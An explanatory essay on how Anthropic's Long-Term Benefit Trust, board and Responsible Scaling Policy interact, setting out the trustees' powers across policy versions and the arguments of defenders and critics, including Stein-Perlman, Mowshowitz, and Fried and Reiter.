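# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on its Responsible Scaling Policy decisions

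## How the trust, the board and the safety policy fit together

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who hold no equity in the company but elect most of its board of directors. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk from its models, the trustees receive reports on what the models can do and how the company safeguards them. Defenders see the trustees as outsiders with no money at stake who can hold a powerful company to its safety promises. Critics doubt that the trustees could stop a release they thought dangerous, or that they would try.

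Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing introduced new classes of stock, so any claim about who holds which power needs a date.

### Why a public benefit corporation was not enough

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that this ties directors to stockholders, who can vote them out or sue them. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock, so directors gain when the share price rises. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether directors may put anyone else's interests first. Anthropic did not address that question because it thought directors' practical incentives all favored stockholders either way.

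Anthropic thought this problem was more serious for an AI company than for most others because of externalities, the costs or benefits that a deal imposes on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public has no contract with it and so no such leverage. Anthropic reasoned that the larger the externalities, the worse the usual arrangement serves outsiders. It expected AI to have larger externalities than any before, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as great gains in health and safety. The laws and norms that restrain other hazardous industries had not caught up with AI.

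The founders first organised Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter, filed with the state of Delaware, names a public purpose. A PBC's directors weigh the stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and against the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. Having this purpose in the charter gives the board legal grounds to hold back a profitable model because it might harm the public.

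Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) gives its board only legal cover for considering the public interest. In 2023 Anthropic described the PBC form as a permission, which lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, the company describes itself as "required to balance" the competing interests. The stronger wording matters less than it seems, because a duty's force depends on who can enforce it, and in an ordinary PBC the rights to elect, remove and sue directors still belong to stockholders. A board could acknowledge the public interest and then do what investors wanted, with little risk of the public holding it to account.

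Anthropic had its trust in place before the board of OpenAI, its main competitor, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to be reinstated five days later. It had written a forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A investment documents in 2021, so the trust was not a reaction to Altman's dismissal. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, but the two companies' designs differ. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Anthropic kept a company with stockholders and directors who answer to them, and added the trust as an unusual kind of stockholder.

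### A stockholder with votes and no money at stake

That stockholder is the trust. When Anthropic closed its Series C investment round in 2023, it amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, and issued it only to the trust. A share normally carries both a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove certain directors, whom the charter calls Class T directors, but gives it almost no financial gain when the company prospers.

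In 2023, the Trust's stock carried only a very small financial claim, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Morley is a law professor at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three advised Anthropic on the Trust's design, so they are more reliable on how it works than on how well it works. By the time of its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described the stock as having no economic rights.

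The number of board seats attached to Class T stock grew in stages. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts four out of seven by October 2026, shortly before the listing, one of them vacant. Class T directors are again a majority of the authorised board in the listed company's structure, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that one of them can take or lose the seat only with the consent of a board committee. If so, saying that "the trust elects a majority" slightly simplifies the listed company's arrangement, and a single seat can decide a vote on a board of seven.

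The trust is also unusual because it is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries. Its trustees manage property to achieve a stated aim, as a Delaware statute allows. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they neglect their duty. The aim of Anthropic's trust is the same as the company's own, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of those it affects.

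The trust has no beneficiaries who could hold the trustees to that duty. Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' duties and rights, gives that role to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share for long enough. Humanity, whose long-term benefit is the trust's purpose, has no standing under the agreement. The trust therefore moves the problem of accountability from the directors to the trustees without fully solving it. Directors now answer to the trustees as well as to stockholders, and the trustees answer in court to the company and its larger investors.

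In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and declined to offer it as a model for others. It expected the trustees to involve themselves in rare events with very high stakes, not in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, it said the trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market. The company's safety policy covers this kind of testing.

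### What the Responsible Scaling Policy is

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. The policy is a voluntary commitment to test the company's models for dangerous abilities and match its protections to the results. It covers only catastrophic risk, meaning harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The original version used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a degree of danger with measures against theft and misuse of the model. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help, would be at ASL-3 and need much stricter protections. If the company's models became too dangerous for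 its existing protections, it promised to pause training or delay release until the protections were adequate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July of that year, is version 3.4 and the ninth to be published. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when the company separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to the second, more demanding list alone, because if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The thresholds remain, including help with making biological weapons and full automation of AI research, but the policy is no longer organised around a ladder of levels. Instead, Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, in which it must argue that the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Who decides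 therefore matters more than it did in 2023, because someone must now judge whether the company weighed risks against benefits honestly, rather than just check whether it has reached a fixed line.

### From a test result to a board seat

A shortage of world-class specialists now holds back the development of new biological weapons. If Anthropic's researchers concluded that a new model could stand in for those specialists, the model would cross one of the current thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

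Staff assess the danger, draft a Risk Report on it and collect criticism from colleagues. The draft goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. Ordinarily, they inform the board and the trustees afterwards, and neither body votes on the decision.

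The board appoints the chief executive and oversees the leadership, so it could replace the people in charge if it lost confidence in how the company handled a dangerous model. It also has a committee on safety and risk, whose members at the time of the prospectus were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Both men hold seats that the trust filled, according to loops's list. But the board also includes executives it oversees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

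The trust is one step further removed from release decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that nothing in the prospectus lets the trustees dismiss the chief executive themselves. If they thought a release reckless, they could try to persuade the Class T directors. If that failed, they could remove those directors and elect others, who would then have to win a board vote against the executives' judgement. The model might be on sale before this process was over. Like every director of the company, the new directors would also have a duty to balance stockholders' interests with the public's, rather than to act as the trustees' agents, and they might look at the same evidence and side with management.

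The trust is deliberately kept at a distance from individual safety decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the consequential decisions and the trust to give directors incentives and advice. On that view, the trust should be judged partly by its influence on directors, not only by whether trustees can block a given model. A director who knows the trustees can remove her, and believes they might, has a reason to ask harder questions about safety at every meeting, even if they never remove anyone.

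### Four kinds of power

People who say that the trust "oversees" safety at Anthropic may mean any of four things, which differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest power is the power to be informed, which requires only that someone tell the trustees something. Examples are the briefings and Risk Reports they receive under the safety policy, and a right attached to Class T stock that entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Timing makes a large difference, because trustees who hear of a plan only afterwards can no longer usefully object and can only decide what to do next time.

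The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Consultation gives the trustees a chance to advise the board before it decides, but the board could adopt a change even if all five opposed it.

Under Anthropic's current policy, some decisions require the trustees' consent. The trustees must approve the choice of outside experts who review Risk Reports. They and the board must also explicitly approve any Risk Report in which the case for going ahead rests largely on the dangers that other developers' models pose anyway. The trustees can therefore block these decisions, but this power gives them no say over other matters.

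The last power is to replace the people who decide. It leaves each decision with the executives or the board, but influences all of them by determining who sits on the board. Class T stock carries this power, and the founders built the trust around it.

The four also rest on different documents. The power to replace directors is in the company's charter, which binds Anthropic under corporate law. The trustees' powers of consent over safety matters are in the RSP, a voluntary policy that the board can rewrite after consulting them. Anthropic gave the trustees their say over outside reviewers in version 3.2, in April 2026, and a board majority could remove it in a later version by the same procedure. The trustees can protect against that through their power over who makes up the majority.

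## What defenders and critics say about the trust

People who have studied the trust disagree about whether the trustees would use their power over the board, and whether they could keep it if they did. Some think the trust is a real check on the company, while others suspect the trustees would lose their powers as soon as they opposed the stockholders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, expects the trust to run Anthropic one day but doubts it is the right kind of body to judge dangerous models. Some governance specialists worry instead that the trust and the founders leave ordinary investors with too little say.

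### A backstop for the mission

The trust is meant to give directors a reason to use the legal latitude described in Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. According to Morley and colleagues, who advised on the design, Anthropic's founders believed that safety and profit go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The lawyers therefore tried to bind the company to its mission while leaving it able to earn money for investors, and they did not design the trustees to be permanent opponents of the business.

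That aim explains why the lawyers limited the trustees as well as the directors. The trustees choose their own successors, but they must first consider the views of the board and the chief executive. They serve short terms so that their colleagues regularly reassess them. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe". The lawyers wanted a way to correct the arrangement because it was new. They made the required supermajority grow over time because they expected the company to learn from experience and thought a firm commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful.

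An Anthropic employee made a more combative case in an online discussion before the listing, while version 2 of the safety policy was in force. A critic had said that Anthropic's leaders controlled appointments to the board. The employee replied that executives may influence the trustees, but the right to choose belongs to the trust. Set out in steps, the defence runs like this:

1. Delaware law leaves the directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion over how to balance profit, the public and the mission, so it matters a great deal who the directors are.
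2. The trust chooses a majority of them, and nobody can take that right away without either the trustees' approval or some extremely difficult amendments.
3. The board consults the trustees before it changes the safety policy, and the trustees receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before the company releases it.
4. The trustees can therefore see whether the company is keeping to its mission, and they can change the people in charge if it isn't.

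The employee thought it fair to call the trust meaningful oversight, and described it as a backstop rather than a day-to-day manager. The employee trusted Anthropic's current leaders but thought the danger would come later, as the financial stakes rose, new people took over, and the balance gradually shifted toward shareholders.

The first two steps are the strongest, and the critic accepted that the trust had formal control of the board. The third step describes an older version of the policy. Under the current one, the trustees usually hear about a decision after the executives have made it. The fourth step is the most doubtful, because trustees who can replace directors may never want to. Judging from outside the company, the critic saw little sign that the trustees did more than defer to Anthropic's executives. To the critic, the directors they had chosen seemed to lack the AI safety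 expertise and the time to supervise the company closely.

Executives will be wary of the trust's power only if they believe the trustees might use it. Anthropic has not always encouraged that belief. TIME reported that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Israel also said that directors chosen by the trust still owe duties to stockholders, and so could probably not act as drastically as OpenAI's directors had. Critics took his statements as evidence that the trust was weak.

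The employee answered that directors have the same legal duties but different incentives. Those the trust appoints will probably own much less of the company than its chief executive does, so they have less to lose from a costly safety decision. Another critic thought Israel's reported claim was probably wrong in law, because the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss a profitable chief executive and win in court if it had properly considered the stockholders' interests. If that is right, Anthropic's directors have more freedom to act than its investors heard in 2023, though they might still be reluctant to test it in court.

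The employee also said that abolishing the trust without a good replacement would be a reason to resign. One person's statement is weak evidence about a staff of thousands, most of whom have a financial interest in the company's success. But if many employees felt the same way, abolishing the trust would drive away people Anthropic could not easily replace, even if its charter allowed the change.

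### The argument that it may be powerless

The best-known doubts about the trust's legal strength come from Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post that also appeared on the website AI Lab Watch. He wrote it in May 2024, when Anthropic had given the public only a general description of the trust. His argument has five steps:

1. A supermajority of stockholders can change the trust, or abolish it, without the trustees' consent.
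2. Nobody outside could tell how hard this was, because Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority must be. If a few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, held much of the stock, they might reach it easily.
3. The stockholders need never use this power. Trustees who know about it may avoid doing anything that stockholders would dislike.
4. Anthropic could have published the figures, or the whole Trust Agreement, at almost no cost if the terms were reassuring.
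5. It chose not to, so the terms are probably weak.

Stein-Perlman objected to Anthropic using the trust to argue that it was trustworthy while withholding the information outsiders needed to check that claim. For example, Anthropic had not said whether the trust had filled the board seat it was due to fill in autumn 2023. He did not think the trustees should have as much power as possible, and he allowed that someone else should perhaps be able to step in if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

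The first three steps need no speculation about Anthropic's motives, and the third matters for any version of the trust. The last two are weaker because they infer weak terms from silence. Silence is evidence of weak terms only to the extent that a company with weak terms is more likely to stay silent than a company with strong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks weak and strong terms are equally likely, and that a company with weak terms would keep them private nine times in ten. If a company with strong terms would do so only twice in ten, silence raises the probability of weak terms from 50 percent to about 82 percent. If it would do so six times in ten, the probability rises only to 60 percent. Stein-Perlman's argument therefore depends on companies with strong terms rarely keeping them private, and he wrote that he could hardly imagine one doing so.

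One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested that the trust's terms might be strong, and that Anthropic was keeping quiet about them to avoid frightening investors. OpenAI's crisis had happened six months earlier, and a company whose trustees could easily upend its leadership might look unreliable to potential investors. The commenter conceded that the major investors probably knew the terms already. Stein-Perlman was not persuaded, because Anthropic sometimes boasts about the trust's independence and about some investors' dislike of it, and he had never heard anyone from the company offer this explanation.

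A complaint elsewhere in the discussion weakens the inference more. Its writer had asked people at Anthropic many times to clarify the company's commitments, and they always said they were unable to. If a company rarely explains its commitments, its silence about particular terms is little evidence of whether they are good or bad. The habit is still a problem, because it leaves the public unable to check the company's claims.

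About two weeks later, Stein-Perlman tested part of his argument against Anthropic's charter, which he obtained from the state of Delaware and described in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Changing the trust's stock required approval from three quarters of the board and from stockholders, whose threshold was due to rise to 85 percent of the ordinary voting power or a set of separate majorities among founders and investors. He called the absence of anything bad "a small positive update" and, after looking into who owned the shares, tentatively described the stockholder threshold as very reasonable. Somebody independent had also told him that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust, which he had feared was a loophole, was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he had not verified this.

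Anthropic had therefore been silent about figures that anyone could order from a state office and that, at least on this reading, were not embarrassing. This counts against the claim that it would have published the terms if they were reassuring. The contents of the Trust Agreement were still unknown, and Stein-Perlman wanted to see it because he thought it would matter more than the charter. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the other key contracts share one set of amendment procedures. If so, the charter's thresholds should also apply to the Trust Agreement, and there is less to fear in the unpublished text than he thought, though only the agreement itself could confirm that.

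Much of the remaining dispute was about the word "powerless". One commenter proposed calling the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the probability of that below 5 percent. The commenter compared the trust to an American president, who has power even though Congress can override a veto. Another commenter replied that a president facing a hostile, disciplined supermajority effectively has no veto.

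The defender and the critic of the trust then argued about OpenAI, whose directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but failed to keep him out. The defender thought a similar dismissal might well have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and noted that prediction markets had often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50%. The critic replied that traders may not have known how strong his position was, so their uncertainty is compatible with the directors never having had a chance.

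Defenders are right that the trust has power, since it can choose directors, even if others can limit that power. But safety depends on whether the trustees can stop Anthropic from doing something both dangerous and lucrative. If they improved the board in ordinary years but lost that confrontation, they would have made Anthropic better run but not much safer. They could still resign in protest and tell the public that something was wrong.

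By the time Anthropic prepared to go public, one early doubt about the trust had eased. In April 2026, the company announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of its board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, returned to the "powerless" discussion later that year and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority, as the company had promised.

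Critics' concerns had also changed. In 2024, Stein-Perlman was worried about Amazon and Google. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor drafting a newspaper article before the listing was more concerned about Anthropic's own founders, whose control might in effect surpass the trust's power on the board once the company went public. The professor called the trust the best mechanism left for holding the heads of AI companies to their stated missions, but admitted that this was faint praise. The professor wanted Anthropic to preserve the trust's full powers and other AI companies to adopt something similar.

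### A governance body, not a safety body

In October 2026 Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus in detail for his newsletter, thezvi. He concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their special share exists, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it will still look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

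A governance body tries to ensure that capable directors without serious conflicts of interest make decisions through a sound process, whereas a safety body has to judge for itself whether a model is dangerous, even when a smooth process has produced the wrong answer. For example, Anthropic's researchers might miss something when they test a new model's ability to help with biological weapons. Trustees who know about governance could confirm that every colleague had commented and every report was complete, and still not know that the model was dangerous.

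Other critics had earlier suggested changes that would make the trust more like a safety body. They wanted at least one trustee to work full-time in the role and the trust to have its own staff. One proposal was to have a researcher on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, report directly to the trustees. Ideally the trust would employ the researcher, so that Anthropic could not fire them for bringing the trustees bad news.

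Mowshowitz's reading of the rest of the prospectus makes the lack of such expertise look more serious. He found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, it plays down the danger of its work and its willingness to pay for safety. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Full automation of AI research is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. If he is right, the trustees may have to judge the safety of something the company considers necessary to its survival.

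Mowshowitz also sees a problem of timing. The founders' share will eventually expire, but he expects this to happen well after the date at which Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. On his timetable, the most dangerous decisions come while the founders are still in charge, before the trustees take over. This directly challenges the employee's defence of the trust as protection against slow drift under future leaders whom nobody has yet had reason to trust.

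A defender could answer that the trust does not need to wait, because its stock already lets it fill most of the board's seats, and the founders' special share carries no vote on those seats. How strong that answer is depends on the one seat that the trust cannot fill or empty without a board committee's consent. A defender could also say that trustees do not need to be scientists, because they can consult experts, and because noticing that executives are hiding something or hurrying a review takes judgement more than technical skill. Both points have some force, but outside experts are useful only if they can examine the models properly and the trustees are prepared to believe them over the company's own staff.

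Mowshowitz questions whether the trustees would recognise a dangerous model. No improvement in the trust's legal position would settle that question, even if Anthropic made the trust impossible to abolish and gave it every seat on the board.

### Too little say for investors

Investors have reason to see the trust's strengths as drawbacks, because they supply the money and bear the loss if directors turn down a profitable product for the sake of the mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, said Anthropic had insulated itself from investor pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes the company's warning that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic tells investors that it might delay or abandon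 business opportunities, and that this could hurt the value of their shares.

Holders of Anthropic's Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, cannot vote the directors out on their own, as stockholders in an ordinary company can. The trust fills most seats, and the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote decides the elections for the rest. KSL noted that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules because the trust controls the board, and that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. KSL also noted that once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so stockholders will not be able to vote on all of them at once. Large American companies have mostly moved toward electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to complaints about pay or strategy.

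Stockholders would also find it hard to show that the company had served its mission badly, because benefit to humanity, unlike profit, has no agreed measure. Experts who spoke to the press around the listing said the filing leaves Anthropic a great deal of freedom to decide what counts as a benefit, according to HeadTopics. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public good became expensive. If directors gave up a billion dollars for a safety benefit that nobody could observe, investors would have trouble telling whether the decision was prudent.

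Investors knew these terms when they chose to buy the shares, and the price rose on the first day of trading. But the price mainly reflects Anthropic's expected earnings, and a buyer who expects enormous profits may accept governance she dislikes. The complaint is also at least as much about the founders as about the trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable for AI safety only up to a point.

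Giving investors less influence would not necessarily make the company safer. The Straits Times recalled that Meta had agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue at annual meetings. In that case the shareholders wanted more caution than the managers did. Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from investors who want slower releases as much as from those who want faster ones.

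### Guardians who do too much

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, have made the most detailed case from the investors' side. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they examine companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed "guardians" sacrifice some of the profit to a social mission. They know of only three such companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude the chocolate company Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control those companies need them to earn money and so mostly want what investors want.

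Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission, while founders, investors and employees who own stock all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody, so they can hurt investors and damage their own mission at the same time.

The paper's first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities.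 Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, a Fortune report on the paper. The directors' decision ultimately led Unilever to give the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

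The second example is OpenAI, where about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the directors dismissed Altman. Altman returned, most of the directors departed, and prominent researchers with a reputation for caring about safety later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. This is harder to establish than the outcome at Ben & Jerry's because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the directors had not acted.

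Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic to run less of this risk than OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees never have to ignore profit, because the trust's purpose includes the stockholders' financial interests as well as the mission, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also block those decisions and appoint the whole board, while Anthropic's trust fills only a majority of seats. Above all, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and say that OpenAI's investors have nothing like it.

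Most of these features worry Stein-Perlman. He fears that trustees will hold back because stockholders might abolish the trust, while Fried and Reiter recommend the arrangement partly because it would restrain them. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He still saw a drawback for investors, because managers who need the trust or its directors to agree may move more slowly in a fast-moving business. Fried and Reiter also accept that the arrangement makes trustees more likely to do too little.

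They expect stockholders to end the trust only if its directors behave unreasonably. If humanity were really in danger, they argue, most stockholders would not strongly oppose the directors' caution, and those who did might fear public criticism or government intervention. This is plausible when everyone can see the danger, but less so when the evidence is mixed, a delay would cost billions of dollars, and a competitor is about to release something similar. Stockholders could then sincerely believe that the trustees were being unreasonable even if the trustees were right.

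The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also suggest that stockholders' power to remove the trustees matters less than either side supposes. Investors in those companies had no such power over the guardians of the mission, who still lost to people the company could not do without. Unilever found a way around the decision of Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and work elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem even if stockholders could not remove them.

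Three companies are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, though they mention its youth, the people in charge and the kill switch as possible reasons. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. The paper dates from May 2026, so its account of stockholders' power describes the company before the listing. According to the Fortune headline, Wall Street had a veto, but Mowshowitz, who had the later prospectus, thought the founders and employees had the power to overrule the trust.

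Fried and Reiter warn that if only one or two AI companies have guardians to protect the public, other companies can take up whatever profitable work the guardians turn down. Even a trust that reliably stopped Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model might only delay the arrival of one.

### Where the views part

Supporters and critics of the trust disagree on five points:

1. What the trustees see and may decide. The employee's defence assumes that they learn about dangers in time to act. Critics want to know when the reports arrive, and whether the trustees can refuse anything after reading them.
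2. What they can do through the board. Choosing directors is a strong power if those directors would overrule the chief executive, and a weak one if they would side with him.
3. Who can override, amend or end the trust. Stein-Perlman worried about large investors and Mowshowitz about the founders, while Fried and Reiter think somebody ought to have this power.
4. How independent the trustees are. Having no equity frees them from one kind of pressure, but they may still depend on Anthropic's executives for information, advice and the names of possible directors.
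5. What the trust has done. Defenders can explain a quiet record as what one would expect of a backstop that nobody has yet needed. Critics see the same record as a sign that the trustees defer to the company.

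## What the safety policy lets the trustees see and decide

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees mostly learn what the company's executives have decided about a model. Since February 2026, they have gained the power to block one kind of decision to go ahead, call for an outside review of the company's risk assessment, and refuse the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Over the same period, Anthropic stopped promising to send the trustees its findings before acting on them.

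### The trust's role in each version

Under version 1.0 of the policy, which Anthropic announced in September 2023, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. Every later version has kept this rule.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, introduced two documents. In a Capability Report, staff set out their tests of a model and argue that it falls safely short of a dangerous threshold. In a Safeguards Report, they argue that the company's protections are good enough for a model that may have reached one. Both went to the board and the trust. Anthropic also chose not to have the board approve its tests in advance because, according to the changelog, its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. This left more of the judgement to the people who wrote and approved the reports. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, in March and May 2025, adjusted the thresholds and a security standard,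 and the changelog lists no change to the trust's role in either.

Version 3.0 replaced both reports with a periodic Risk Report in February 2026. Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic authorised the trustees to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and made regular briefings a formal requirement.

| Decision | Versions | What reaches the trustees, and when | Who decides | Trust's role |
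|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model after a full assessment | 2.0 to 2.2 | The decision, the Capability or Safeguards Report, and internal and external feedback, before the company goes ahead | Chief executive and RSO | Informed |
| Using temporary protections until the full ones are ready | 2.0 to 2.2 | The plan, at no stated time | Chief executive and RSO | Informed |
| Approving a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | 3.0 to 3.4 | The decision, the report and internal feedback, promptly after approval | Chief executive and RSO | Informed |
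| Approving a Risk Report when the risks from other developers' models play a major role in the case for going ahead | 3.0 to 3.4 | The report, for approval | Board and trustees | Consent |
| Choosing outside reviewers | 3.0 and 3.1 | The choice of reviewers, for comment | Anthropic | Consulted |
| Choosing outside reviewers | 3.2 to 3.4 | The choice of reviewers, for approval | Anthropic and trustees | Consent |
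| Holding an outside review | 3.2 to 3.4 | The review, once the reviewers finish | Trustees can require one | Can demand |
| Changing the policy | 1.0 to 3.4 | The proposed change, before the board approves it | Board | Consulted |
| Handling reports that someone broke the policy | 2.0 to 3.4 | Nothing that the policy requires | Management, which reports to the board | None |

### Notice without a veto

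In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had decided to deploy a model, they would share the decision with the board and the trust "before moving forward". They would also share the report behind it and any criticism from inside or outside the company.

The trustees had no veto because Anthropic had to notify them before a release but did not have to wait for their answer. Anthropic set no minimum time between the notice and the release, so a report that reached the trustees the evening before a launch would have met the requirement. If a trustee replied that the tests were unconvincing, the executives could still go ahead. Anthropic later made release depend on the trustees' agreement in one kind of case.

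Notice is still useful because executives who know that outsiders will read their reasoning have an incentive to justify their decisions well. The trustees also received the internal feedback, so executives would have had difficulty hiding any staff objections from them. If trustees hear of a planned launch while it can still be stopped, they can call the directors they elected, who supervise the chief executive. The documents also stay on file, so if a model later turns out to be more dangerous than its Capability Report claimed, the trustees can check whether the executives made an honest mistake or ignored a warning. They would want to know that before considering changes to the board.

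The value of the trustees' involvement also depends on how clear the evidence is. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, one of the thresholds then in force. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A trustee can add little to a clear test score. But when two executives of a company that wants to sell the model have to make a judgement call, an outsider who asks how they reached it may change their conclusion.

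But a trustee has to know what to ask. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full abilities, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one. Without these techniques, a test can make a model look weaker than it is. The company's internal Capability Report disclosed the problem, and Anthropic thought the risk of serious underestimation was low. Anyone who read the report could have learned of the problem, but deciding whether it mattered takes someone who has run such tests, and under version 2.2 the trustees had no right to an expert of their own. This is a concrete example of Mowshowitz's worry about a governance body that isn't a safety body.

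### Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, soon after version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14. The company applied the stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined that threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The rules in force at the time show where in the process a trustee could have commented, but not whether any trustee did.

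A trustee's first chance to raise questions came with the policy change, before the model reached the executives. ASL-3 includes a security standard that protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have access to the systems that handle the weights or can request it. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by getting around the safeguards than by stealing the weights. The board had to consult the trust about the change, so a trustee could have asked why the company was relaxing the standard just before it released a model that would have to meet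 it. The board could have approved the change even if the answer had not satisfied her.

Then the staff tested the model. They had to try versions without the usual safety training and assume that attackers could get around the safeguards. Ideally, they would finish within about a month. The trustees had no part in this stage, and Anthropic did not have to tell them how it was going.

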